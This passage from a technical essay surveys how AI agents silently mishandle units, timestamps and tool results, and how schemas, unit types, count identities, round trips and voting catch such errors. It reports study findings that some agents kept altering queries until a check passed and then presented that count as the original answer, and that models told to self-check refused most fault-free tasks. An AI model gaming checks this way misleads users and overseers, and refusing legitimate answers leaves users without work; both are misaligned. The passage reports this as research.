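The easiest place to declare a unit is the field's name. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units* recommends `amount_cents` over `amount` and `timeout_ms` over `timeout`. A model has to write the name just before the number, whereas a description that mentions cents may be thousands of tokens earlier. This is plausible, but the post doesn't test it. Direct conversion got only 56% of the weather records right even though the fields `temp_f` and `wind_mph` had units in their names, although some of the failures may have come from the timestamp.

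A validator also can't interpret a field name, so it treats `temp_f` and `temp_c` alike. It can check a value-with-unit object, such as `{"value": 18.5, "unit": "Cel"}`, because the unit has its own field. An enumeration can limit that field to the units the receiver supports, much as an enumeration of departments eliminated the failed people searches.

The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), a standard that FHIR health records use, defines codes for units, such as `Cel` for degrees Celsius. Free text such as "gal" doesn't show which gallon the sender meant, but UCUM has `[gal_us]` for the American gallon and `[gal_br]` for the British one. Capital letters matter, since `mg` is a milligram and `Mg` is a megagram, which is a billion times as much.

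Standard codes also let software reject a conversion. A UCUM library can't convert milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre unless the programmer names the substance or supplies its molar weight, which makes it harder to accidentally apply the conversion factor for glucose to cholesterol.

tianpan.co recommends representing money as a whole number of the currency's smallest units and a currency code. `{"amount_minor": 4200, "currency": "USD"}` means $42, but with `JPY` it means 4,200 yen, because the yen has no smaller unit in use. An agent that multiplies every price by 100 would overcharge Japanese customers a hundredfold. The Kuwaiti dinar is divided into 1,000 fils, so 4200 means 4.2 dinars. It is safest for the model to copy the price and currency and for ordinary code to look up the number of decimal places.

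Timestamps in the internet standard RFC 3339 must end in Z or an offset from UTC, such as +02:00. That is enough for a weather reading, but a meeting next year should also have a named time zone, such as Europe/Amsterdam, because a government may change its clock rules before then.

### The weather schema rewritten

The weather service could declare its conventions like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
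  "required": ["temperature", "wind_speed", "recorded_at"],
  "properties": {
    "temperature": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["value", "unit"],
      "properties": {
        "value": {"type": "number"},
        "unit": {"enum": ["Cel", "[degF]"]}
      }
    },
    "wind_speed": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["value", "unit"],
      "properties": {
        "value": {"type": "number"},
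        "unit": {"enum": ["km/h", "[mi_i]/h"]}
      }
    },
    "recorded_at": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "T\\d{2}:\\d{2}:\\d{2}(Z|[+-]\\d{2}:\\d{2})$"
    }
  }
}
```

The pattern requires times to end with a Z or an offset. Because the schema accepts both the old and the new units, the model can copy each number with its unit and leave the conversion to the receiving program. The dark matter project made the same change by moving all its conversions into one registry.

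| Original mistake | What the model might write now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius figure copied unchanged | 18.5 with `Cel` | Correct, since the receiver converts it to 65.3 °F |
| | 18.5 with no unit | Loud |
| | 18.5 with `[degF]` | Still silent |
| km/h figure copied unchanged | 15.3 with `km/h` | Correct, since the receiver converts it to 9.51 mph |
| | 15.3 with no unit | Loud |
| | 15.3 with `[mi_i]/h` | Still silent |
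| 14:30 UTC read as Amsterdam time | `2026-06-23T14:30:00` | Loud |
| | `2026-06-23T14:30:00+02:00` | Still silent |
| Milliseconds in place of seconds | 1782225000000 | Loud, because the field accepts only text |

The errors that remain silent all involve a false label. They should be less common than failed conversions, because copying a label takes no arithmetic. But the new schema also makes it possible for the model to convert the temperature and keep the old label. It then writes 65.3 with `Cel`, and the receiver converts that to 149.5 °F. Models in the dark matter project sometimes converted a value without recording the conversion.

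### Units as types in a programming language

A program can read a value with its unit and then lose the unit, because most programming languages store 18.5 °C and 18.5 °F as the same plain number. A unit type keeps the unit attached to the number, so the compiler rejects calculations that mix units.

The computer scientist Andrew Kennedy worked out much of the theory in the 1990s. He proved that a program that passes such a check can't depend on how long a metre is. If the metre were half as long, the number for every length in the input would double, and so would the number for a length in the output. Allen (2026) explains in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* that this guarantee ruled out converting metres to feet, because the right factor depends on the length of each unit.

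Kennedy later brought unit types to Microsoft's F# language, where programmers write their own conversion factors and give each one a unit. The compiler checks a factor's unit but not its size. Danish and colleagues (2024) found an equation in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. In F#, a factor of 10⁻⁶ micrograms per gram would pass the check because its unit is right, but the result would be too small by a factor of a trillion.

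Allen's calculus, a small formal language published in September 2026, adds a typed conversion and takes the factors from a list of declarations. This expression does not type-check, because the two lengths have different units:

5 m + 10 ft

With an explicit conversion, it does:

5 m + (10 ft in m) = 5 m + 3.048 m = 8.048 m

Converting 10 feet to seconds would be a type error, since a length is not a time.

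A separate checker compares the declarations with each other. Suppose a list contains yard = 3 foot, foot = 0.3048 metre and a mistyped yard = 0.9 metre. Converting a yard to metres through feet gives 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144 metres, which contradicts the third entry, so the checker rejects the list. If the mistyped entry were the only one for the yard, the checker could not detect the error.

For many programs, Allen's method can also determine whether a wrong conversion factor would affect the answer. A wrong factor for metres to feet does not affect the answer if the program converts a length to feet and back, because the two factors cancel out, but it does if the program converts only to feet. A computer has checked the proofs of all these results.

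The conversion in this calculus multiplies by a factor, so it can convert a rise of 10 °C to Fahrenheit but not a thermometer reading of 18.5 °C, which also needs 32 added. *CORSIKA 8* (Alameddine, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that could separate the two. The software simulates the particle showers that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, and gives positions and displacements different types. Adding a displacement to a position produces another position. A program could similarly treat a thermometer reading as a position and a rise in temperature as a displacement.

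CORSIKA 8 is also less strict about units than Allen's calculus. It converts every value to a base unit on entry and then checks only the dimension, such as length or time. In a system like this, adding 5 metres to 10 feet compiles and gives the right answer, but adding a length to a time still causes a compile error.

Such mistakes are common enough to justify the checks. Ore and colleagues (2017) ran an automatic detector on 213 open-source robotics systems and found inconsistent units in 11% of them.

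### What unit types leave out

A type checker relies on the unit someone assigned to a value when it entered the program. If a sensor measures 100 metres and the code labels the reading as 100 feet, every later conversion will be correct, but the result will be too small by a factor of 3.28.

Some quantities share a dimension but mean different things. Torque (the turning force on a bolt) and energy both have the dimensions of force multiplied by distance, so a program could add 50 newton-metres of torque to 50 joules of energy without a type error. Likewise, a price of €100 before tax and one of €121 after tax are both in euros. A programmer can create separate types for net and gross prices, but only after noticing that the difference matters.

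Unit types also protect data only inside the program. Allen proves that a running program doesn't need to store the units, because the compiler has already checked them. That saves time and memory, but the program will then write a bare number to a JSON file unless somebody adds the unit. Both of the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground programs could have had perfect unit types and still exchanged a file of numbers in pound-force seconds. The protection carries over only if the sender writes the unit into the message and the receiver uses that unit instead of assuming one.

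Agents often get results with no declared format or units. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. All had an input schema, but only 234 (13%) had an output schema.

Even a well-described result may change on its way to the model. An MCP tool can return structured data alongside a text version, and the agent framework, which connects the model to its tools, controls what gets passed on. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent the same valid results through four frameworks. Google's framework met the requirements at the interface to the model in all four ordinary tests of structured data, OpenAI's and LangChain's in one each, and Microsoft's in none. The data often survived as text that a model can read,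 but a program that expects a separate field can't use it.

In one test, the structured data contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". With default settings, OpenAI's and LangChain's frameworks passed on "allow". Patodiya wrote the test cases to expose such differences, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. A schema check caught none of 36 planted changes in meaning that left the message valid.

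### The quality of tool descriptions

When a schema doesn't declare a convention, the model depends on the tool's written description. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code across 10,831 MCP servers. They found 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and only 203 in which it gave the wrong type. Another 3,093 cases had no description of what the tool returned.

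Some descriptions are wrong about what the tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined 19,200 tools in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) and found that 9.9% did something different from their description or had effects it didn't mention. One tool described as providing local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. The problem affected 35% of servers, though 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the cases. The most common fault was describing a function that the code didn't have. A further 11.3% of tools had no description.

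Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools. They found at least one defect in 97.1% and unclear parameters in 84.3%. The first figure reflects a demanding standard that counted weak or missing examples as defects. Unclear parameters are more worrying. For example, the description of a tool for historical share prices required either a period or "start and end", but didn't define those two parameters or their date format. A model asked about last March may then request several years of prices. A revised version has `start_date` and `end_date`, both in the form yyyy-mm-dd, which also makes the order of month and day clear.

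Official servers from companies such as PayPal and GitHub scored no better than volunteers' servers, so a server's units are worth checking even when a company publishes it.

### What declarations cost

Longer descriptions take up space in every prompt. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports complaints about prompts of around 11,700 tokens, in which 40% of the tokens were instructions for MCP tools. When Hasan and colleagues rewrote descriptions to fix every kind of defect, the median success rate of four models rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps rose by 67%. Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. The models, including GPT-4.1, are now old, and newer ones may handle long descriptions better.

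This is a good argument against long descriptions, but a much weaker one against declaring units. The rewritten descriptions included worked examples, a tool's limitations and advice on when to use it. Hasan and colleagues found that leaving out the examples did no measurable harm and shorter versions often worked as well as the full ones. Changing `timeout` to `timeout_ms` adds only a token or two. Validators and unit types add nothing to the prompt, because they run in ordinary code.

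The larger part of the effort, as with context interchange, is finding out what each field means, but anyone who writes a correct adapter has to do this anyway. The work can also start with the fields where a wrong guess is both easy to make and harmful, such as amounts of money, times and physical measurements, and leave out fields that need no unit, such as surnames.

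## Checks that test results against rules that must hold

A unit label can itself be wrong. For example, a model might leave a Celsius figure of 18.5 unconverted but write it with the code for Fahrenheit. To catch this error, a program has to test the value, usually without a right answer to compare it with. Software testers call this difficulty the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any way of determining whether an output is correct. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) ranks this problem among the biggest challenges in testing.

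One option is to test an invariant, a property that every correct result must have, such as the parts of a bill adding up to its total. A violation shows that something is wrong, but passing the test shows much less, because a wrong result may also satisfy the invariant.

### Limits and totals

The simplest invariant is a range. If the correct values of a field lie between *L* and *H*, an error that multiplies them by *k* is certain to push them out of the range only if *k* is greater than *H*/*L*. Most adults weigh between 40 and 200 kg, so *H*/*L* is 5. Entering grams as kilograms multiplies a weight by 1,000 and always fails the check. Entering pounds as kilograms multiplies it by only 2.2, so a 70 kg patient is recorded as 154 kg and passes. The dark matter project's check on the size of its inputs worked because the mistakes it was meant to catch were very large.

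Averages vary less than single values. If a hospital's average adult weight jumps from 75 kg to 165 kg overnight, somebody has probably changed a unit. This check works for a generated adapter, which repeats its mistake in every record, but if direct conversion gets one record in a hundred wrong, the average rises only to 75.9 kg.

A program can also learn from past data what limits to check, but these limits often miss a wrong number that looks ordinary. Dip and colleagues tested rules that a program had learned from correct API replies. The rules flagged 3.5% of runs with a planted fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

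Reconciliation compares totals from both sides of a transfer, such as the number of invoices sent and received and the sums of their amounts. It can also expose a faulty query. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives the example of a customer, Jane, who places one $1,000 order for a laptop and a phone. A query for her spending on electronics combines the table of orders with the table of items. This produces one row per item, each with the full amount of the order, so Jane appears to have spent $2,000.

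A customer's spending on electronics can't exceed her total spending, so comparing the result with Jane's total of $1,000 exposes the mistake. But if she had also placed a $3,000 order for a sofa, her total would be $4,000 and the comparison would miss the mistake. Running the same query for all categories is a stricter test, because the result should equal her total. It would return $5,000 instead of $4,000, because it still counts the first order twice.

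A grand total misses errors that cancel out. If a model books $50 of rent as travel, the category totals change but the grand total doesn't. Counting records misses even more. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, counted elements such as the ingredients in a recipe before and after language models edited documents. Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest models did most of theirs by changing content they left in place. Record counts are therefore less useful with better models, and sums by category matter more.

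### How an output must change with its input

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how an output must change when the input changes in a known way. The tester runs the program on both inputs and compares the outputs. For example, if a temperature rises by 10 °C, the converted value must rise by 18 °F. An adapter that copies the Celsius figure unchanged fails this check because its output rises by only 10. If an adapter multiplies by 9/5 but doesn't add 32, its output still rises by 18, so finding the error requires a test against a known answer, such as 0 °C = 32 °F.

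*Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (2022) lists six patterns that researchers have proposed for testing web APIs: equivalence, equality, subset, disjoint, complete and difference. The subset pattern applies when a search gains an extra condition, because the new results must all be among the old ones. It doesn't catch a server that ignores the added condition, because the server returns the same records both times and every list is a subset of itself. The complete pattern is stricter because searches that divide up the records must together return all of them.

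Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su used a similar idea to test database software. They split a query into parts and compared the combined results with those of the original query. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021), they found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite. Of these, 77 were logic bugs and the rest caused errors or crashes.

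Someone who understands the system usually has to come up with the relations. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) instead uses language models to propose relations for a web API and write the test code. On two real APIs, the models produced working tests that covered many of the available operations. However, many tests of this kind never reach the comparison because the server crashes or doesn't match its documentation. A model may also misread the documentation and build that error into the test.

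### Counting what a filter leaves out

SilentGuard, which Dip and colleagues published in November 2026, tests an agent's searches while the agent is working. It runs in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. Its main rule concerns searches that return only a count. If *N*(*A*) is the number of records that meet condition *A*, then for any further condition *C*,

*N*(*A* and *C*) + *N*(*A* and not *C*) = *N*(*A*)

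Suppose a catalogue contains 400 samples, 120 of them from tumours. Of all the samples, 30 from tumours and 100 others passed quality control. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed.

| Server | Tumour, passed | Tumour, not passed | Sum | All tumour samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Ignores the quality condition | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 220 | 300 | 520 | 120 |
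| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Without the check, the agent sees only the first number in a row, and any of the four could be right. If the server ignores the quality condition, the identity fails because 120 plus 120 does not equal 120. The harness sends the two extra queries itself and repeats the test for each condition, so a search with three conditions needs six extra queries.

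SilentGuard also has checks for other kinds of request. If a search returns a list, every record must meet the search conditions and none may appear twice. If an API publishes its parameters, the harness rejects a request that uses any unlisted parameter. It can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes, much like SilentProbe's three-call comparison.

### Silent faults in 11 of 15 public APIs

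Dip and colleagues tested 15 public APIs that researchers use. They sent each one a search without a filter, the same search with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. For example, they sent NCBI's gene database `organism=human` as a separate parameter, although it expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text.

Ten APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The other five returned an error.

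| API | Contents | Count returned | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | Drug-like molecules | 2,921,148 | 4,225 |
| NCBI | Genes | 37,885 | 1,567 |
| GitHub | Software projects | 55,661 | 17,225 |
| iNaturalist | Wildlife sightings | 18,185 | 11,212 |

ChEMBL's count was 691 times too large, which might make a chemist suspicious. iNaturalist's was only 1.6 times too large, so even an expert would have little reason to question it. Changing the filter's value exposed 26 of the 28 ignored names.

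The researchers also found two other kinds of silent fault. Six of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records per page than requested, without reporting an error. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as an invalid date. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. The tests were deliberate probes, so this figure measures how APIs respond to certain mistakes, not how often agents make them.

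### When correct counts break the identity

The count identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it, and missing values break this assumption. Suppose that of the 120 tumour samples, 30 passed quality control, 80 failed and 10 have no result. In SQL, a comparison with a missing value evaluates to unknown, and a search returns only records for which the condition is true. Both searches therefore leave out the 10 samples with no result. The two counts add up to 110 instead of 120, so the identity fails even though all three counts are correct.

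Adding a third search, for records with no result, fixes this because 30 + 80 + 10 = 120. Rigger and Su divided their database queries into these three parts, but SilentGuard uses only two. Aref and colleagues would instead remove missing-value markers from query languages, which would restore the two-part rule. Some APIs may count a missing result as "not passed". The two-part rule then holds, since 30 + 90 = 120, but the 90 includes 10 samples that nobody tested.

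The identity held for all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but 25 queries are too few to show how often missing values cause false alarms. An organisation could test the rule on fields it knows to be incomplete before using it.

A server that can't process the word "not" also causes a false alarm. It may correctly report 30 samples that passed, then drop the "not" from the second search and return 30 again. Because 30 + 30 doesn't equal the total of 120, the harness rejects a correct count. Estimated totals and records added between the two queries can also break the identity.

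### A right answer to a different question

The identity can also hold when the agent has asked the wrong question. Suppose a user wants the tumour samples collected in 2024, but the agent filters by the year in which staff registered them. If staff registered 50 of the 120 samples in 2024, the server returns counts of 50 for that year and 70 for the rest. These add up to 120, even if only 40 samples were collected in 2024. The identity is therefore evidence that the API applied the agent's filter correctly, but not that the filter matched what the user meant. A search for "used" cars instead of certified pre-owned ones would also pass.

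Such errors were common in the researchers' own tests. They replayed 60 wrong answers that agents had given after searching real APIs with SilentGuard running. Adding the count identity would have caught only 8 of them. In another 14, the agent had dropped a condition, which left nothing to test. In the remaining 38, the agent had written a different query whose counts were consistent, for example by searching for plain words instead of using a field.

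A server can also be consistently wrong. If a search for samples in "batch 1" also returns those in "batch 10", and the search for all other samples leaves them out, the two counts still add up to the total. The researchers built an API that adjusted its replies to make the counts add up. The full check caught 2.8% of its wrong counts. Detecting the rest requires a source other than the API, such as a downloaded copy of the catalogue.

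### Converting a value there and back

A round trip converts a value and then converts the result back. If *f* is the conversion and *g* its reverse, two laws should hold:

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*

*f*(*g*(*y*)) = *y*

Round-trip tests don't need known correct outputs, but both round-trip laws can hold when the conversion is wrong. A speed of 100 km/h is 62.1 mph. If an adapter multiplies by 1.609 instead of dividing, it returns 160.9 mph. The reverse conversion then divides by 1.609 and gives exactly 100. Any mistake that the return step undoes will pass, such as swapping two columns and then swapping them back, and so will an adapter that does nothing.

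A correct conversion can still fail a round-trip check if it loses detail, because nobody can recover "Paris" from "France". Round trips therefore detect lost information well but often miss a consistent misinterpretation. They are more useful if the return step is independent of the first. For example, if a model wrongly converts 100 km/h to 160.9 mph, a reviewed formula that multiplies miles per hour by 1.609 would return 258.9 km/h, which doesn't match the original.

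Laban and colleagues used round trips to test 19 language models on documents from 52 fields of work. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then had to merge them back into the original. Each step ran in a new session, so the model couldn't remember what it had done. After 20 edits, or ten round trips, the documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% with GPT-5.4, all of which now have successors. Most of the damage came from a few round trips in which the score dropped by at least 10 points, while many others were almost perfect.

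The method assumes that the second step won't cancel an error made in the first. Laban and colleagues consider this very unlikely because models' errors vary randomly. That is reasonable for a lost ledger entry, but less so for a wrong exchange rate. In one of their tasks, the model converts the ledger's amounts to euros, and if it multiplies by a wrong rate, it may well divide by the same rate on the way back. They acknowledge that a high score shows only that the content survived, not that the first edit was correct. A low score is stronger evidence, because the models nearly always attempted at least part of the task.

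### What a round trip hides in the middle

In *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution* (August 2026), Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti reported a round-trip test that used ten pairs of database schemas and class diagrams, which describe the same data as a program sees it. For each pair, they made ten changes by hand, such as renaming a class or splitting it in two. A language model received the changed schema and had to write the matching diagram, then recreate the schema from its own diagram. The test had answer keys for both the diagram and the recreated schema.

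The table shows how many of the 100 round trips had the right change at each stage, and how many of the final schemas opened without an error in standard software.

| Model | Right change in the diagram | Right change in the final schema | Final schema opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 88 | 82 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75 | 70 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 74 | 68 | 65 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 55 | 46 | 70 |

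For Qwen3-Next, far more schemas opened without an error than contained the right change, so opening was a poor sign of success. The models did best on small changes. When they had to split or merge classes, they often made the main change but missed some of the dependent links and constraints. All four models now have successors, which would probably do better.

Errors in the diagram had two effects on the final schema. Sometimes the schema kept the flaw but still opened normally, which Dao and colleagues call error masking. A validator would accept such a schema, but comparing it with the original would reveal the flaw. At other times, the model corrected the flaw when it recreated the schema, which they call self-healing. The comparison then finds nothing wrong, although the diagram is still faulty.

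Judging by the scores, self-healing can make a considerable difference. When DeepSeek V3 had to split a class, on average 66% of the lines in its diagrams were correct, compared with 88% in its final schemas. For Gemini 2.5 with renamed classes, the figures were 88% and almost 100%. Some of the gap may come from harmless differences in how the models wrote the diagrams, since the score compares exact lines. Even so, a team that wants to use the intermediate diagrams should check them directly.

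### Two adapters for the same job

Another test is to build two adapters separately and compare their output. If one converts 15.3 km/h to 9.51 mph and the other returns 15.3 mph, at least one is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but it can run on every live record and doesn't require knowing the correct output. It should allow for small rounding differences.

The test depends on the adapters being independent. If both developers worked from a manual that gave the wrong unit, their adapters will agree on the wrong answer. The test works better when the adapters rely on different information, as the two separate calculations of the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster firings did.

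Two correct systems may also disagree because they follow different conventions. In a talk, *finding bugs in database systems via query partitioning at oopsla 20* (2020), Rigger quotes the makers of the database CockroachDB, who couldn't check its answers against those of Postgres. The two interpret some queries slightly differently, and it was hard to write queries that should give identical results in both. Two adapters with the same target schema are easier to compare, because the schema's conventions should settle most disagreements.

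### Warning the agent or withholding the value

A check is useful only if its failure triggers a response. Dip and colleagues compared several such responses using 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 invented records. They planted six kinds of fault in the server, such as an ignored filter, and each fault recurred on every call. The table gives the average results for seven open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick.

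| Response to a failed check | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warn the agent and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The warning alone made little difference. The agents noticed it but still gave a number. With an earlier version, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to give no answer helped much more, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave a wrong answer in more than 4% of runs.

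Telling agents that APIs can be unreliable and that they could decline to answer didn't help when the agents had no failed check to act on. In that condition, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

A separate experiment shows why the evidence matters. After each search, a judge model (gpt-oss-120b) decided whether the result was trustworthy. In some runs, the judge could see the counts from SilentGuard's extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an order that the harness enforced.

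| What the judge saw | Wrong answers with advice | Wrong answers with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The search and its result | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The search, its result and the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra counts, the judge had almost no evidence to use, so enforcing its verdicts was useless. With them, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. But when its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

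The harness also has to hide the rejected count from the agent. In another version, which accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the rejected count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these wrong answers came from agents that kept changing the query until one passed, then reported that query's count as the answer to the original question.

Newer models also accepted the faulty counts. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a fault, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59.0%. With SilentGuard, the figures were 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.4%. When the researchers told these models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers were wrong, but their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of those tasks. Ordinary code can compare three counts, so there is little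 reason to have a model do it. OpenAI has since released newer models. The researchers can't publish the logs of these runs because of their employer's rules.

### Results on real APIs

The count identity can detect most of the planted faults, so the 1.7% is a best case. On nine real APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check, the seven open models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and a correct one in 3.5%. With SilentGuard, 21.3% of answers were wrong and 69.5% were correct. For the three GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

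Most of this improvement came from rejecting parameters that weren't on the API's published list. That check alone left 21.0% of answers wrong, about the same as the full system. Its error message also listed the permitted parameters, which helped agents rewrite their requests and find the right answer. Far more errors remained on the four APIs, including NCBI's, where the filter belongs inside the search text, because the parameter list doesn't cover what agents write there.

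The list didn't help when the parameter's name was right but its value was wrong. In one test, the documentation for iNaturalist told agents to write dates as day/month/year, a format that the API ignores. With only the parameter check, every answer was wrong. Full SilentGuard also changed the filter's value and compared the counts. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0% of the tasks, but 77.1% went unanswered and only 2.9% were answered correctly. Four of the seven wrong answers passed because somebody had added or removed sightings between the two searches, which changed the count even though the API had ignored the date.

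### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. In the main test, it reduced the share of correct answers in runs with a fault from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of these losses probably came from the server that dropped the word "not", since its original count was usually right. In runs without a fault, average accuracy was 84.9% with and without SilentGuard.

The overall loss of answers depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of searches are faulty, the researchers calculate that agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Per hundred tasks, that is about 65 correct and 2 wrong answers with SilentGuard, compared with 68 correct and 22 wrong without it. For most purposes, avoiding 20 wrong answers is worth losing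 3 correct ones.

The trade is worse when the agent has to list records instead of counting them. On kinds of fault that the researchers added after completing SilentGuard, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. Withholding is worthwhile if the cost of a wrong answer, relative to the value of a correct one, is greater than

correct answers lost / wrong answers avoided

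For the counts in the main test, this ratio is (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.2. For the lists, it is (56.7 − 7.1) / (37.8 − 11.5) ≈ 1.9, so a wrong list must do nearly twice as much harm as a correct one does good. That is likely for a list of patients to call back about a drug recall, but not for a list of articles to read.

SilentGuard's checks also roughly doubled the average time of a run with a fault, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and almost tripled its token use. If the harness stopped at the first failed test, it would catch the same faults with an average of 2.3 extra queries instead of 5.2.

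### Retrying, repairing and always returning something

Sending the request again helps only if the fault is temporary. Some of the faults planted in ToolMaze affect only the first call. On tasks with these faults, agents completed 60.4% when the harness sent every request twice, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. On the nine real APIs, sending requests twice left 89.5% of answers wrong, because the server ignored the filter both times. On ToolMaze, sending every request twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so a harness should retry only requests that don't change anything.

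The harness can also try to repair the result by counting the records another way. On the faults the researchers designed this method for, it gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones, which is much better than withholding nearly everything. They then tried six new kinds of fault, with 36 tasks each.

| Response | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
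| Withhold the count | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repair the count | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Repair produced more correct answers than withholding but almost twice as many wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong answers as verified. Users would probably trust those 49 more than ordinary answers. Repair is a good choice when the fault is known and there is a reliable second method, such as a reviewed formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. SAGAI-MID's fallback, which always returns something, carries the same risk as these repairs unless it marks its output as a guess.

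Not every failed check justifies withholding a value. Failing the count identity leaves little doubt that there is an error if no values are missing, but a rule learned from past data may be wrong. SilentGuard estimates the false alarm rate of a learned rule as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of correct examples that fitted it. It withholds a value only if this estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 examples. With fewer, it shows the value with a warning. The learned rules in the ToolMaze tests had at most 52 examples each, so they led only to warnings.

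Someone also has to deal with each withheld value. An agent can tell its user that it couldn't determine the count, but an adapter that converts records overnight has no user to tell. It has to store the rejected record and alert a person, or the record may go unnoticed, as the orders in the VA's unknown queue did.

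## Checks by a second model or a person

Many silent errors break no rule that software could test. For example, an agent might count tumour samples by the wrong year. To catch such a mistake, a second model or a person must judge what the user meant. A second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first, and models often make the same mistakes.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again. In majority voting, a program sends the same request several times and keeps the most common answer. Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues (2024), in *Schema Matching with Large Language Models*, used this method to match nine pairs of tables from the health databases MIMIC-IV and OMOP. They sent each prompt three times. If the replies left out a pair of columns or had no majority on it, the program recorded the pair as unknown.

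Many wrong matches remained after voting. With its best prompt, GPT-4 proposed 84 matches on average, of which about 38 were right. Larsen and Moghaddam credit Parciak and colleagues with showing that voting cut hallucination from 24% to 8%, but the Parciak paper doesn't contain those figures. Parciak and colleagues used voting in every experiment, so they had no results without voting for comparison.

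Korini and Bizer did make such a comparison in 2026. They ran each step of their program three times, combined the results by voting, and passed only the combined result to the next step. This gave Qwen-3.6-27B an F1 of 0.84, compared with an average of 0.71 for three separate runs. GPT-5.2 improved only from 0.81 to 0.84. Qwen's separate runs also varied more than GPT-5.2's, which fits the idea that voting removes mistakes that change from run to run. But the separate runs used a less random setting, so voting may not explain the whole difference.

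### What three votes are worth

Suppose three voters choose between two answers, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the voters always err together, it stays at 10%.

Real voters fall in between. Suppose 5% of records mislead all three voters, and their other errors are independent. Each voter is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring that below 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the share of wrong majorities approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

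Majority voting can make results worse when models share a default reading of an ambiguous field. Suppose a model reads 03/04/95 with the month first 80% of the time, but the supplier puts the day first. A single reading is right 20% of the time, while a majority of three independent readings is right only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Voting also makes the wrong answer look more reliable, because all three votes agree on it in about half of cases (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

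### How often models share a mistake

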